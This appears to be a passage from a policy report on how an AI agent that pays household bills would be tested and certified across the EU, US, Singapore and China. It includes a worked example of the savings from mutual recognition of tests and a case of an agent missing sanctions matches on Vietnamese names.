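The company has less compulsory paperwork outside China than readers may infer from the table. Singapore's framework is voluntary, and the US has no federal register of agents. The EU's AI Act doesn't class an agent that pays a family's bills as high-risk, so the company doesn't have to prepare the Act's technical file or register the agent in its database. Buyers may still ask for the description and the test results before signing a contract.

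China's requirements may change the product. If the underlying model isn't on file with the Chinese authorities, the company would need to have it filed or switch to a model that is already on file. A new model might misread invoices that the old one handled correctly, or follow different hidden instructions. The company would then have two agents with the same name, and tests of one would be weak evidence about the other.

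Under mutual recognition, an authority in one country accepts tests or certificates from another, even if the two countries' rules differ. For example, if each market required 1,000 tests, 700 might be the same everywhere, such as checking that the agent stops before paying a new recipient, and 300 might cover local conditions.

| Arrangement | Calculation | Total tests |
|---|---|---|
| Every market repeats everything | 4 × 1,000 | 4,000 |
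| Recognition, with one model everywhere | 700 + 4 × 300 | 1,900 |
| Recognition, with a different model in China | 2 × 700 + 4 × 300 | 2,600 |

In this hypothetical case, recognition would save 2,100 tests with one model and 1,400 with two. Today the saving would be far smaller, because most of these markets don't require official tests of such an agent. Mutual recognition becomes valuable only once several countries make such tests compulsory.

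Local tests would still matter. In Tuan and Sanyal's trial, the Vietnamese bank's agent missed matches on a sanctions list because a rule dropped the accents from Vietnamese names. A foreign laboratory that tested the agent only with English names would have passed it.

China's Opinions encourage testing bodies to recognise one another's results, but do not state whether this includes foreign ones. The AI Act allows testing bodies from outside the EU to assess high-risk systems if their country has an agreement with the EU. This wouldn't help the household agent because it isn't high-risk.

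An agreement would also have to cover updates. If the company changed when its agent asks for approval, officials in Singapore or China could not tell from a foreign certificate for the old version whether the new version still asks before making a payment.
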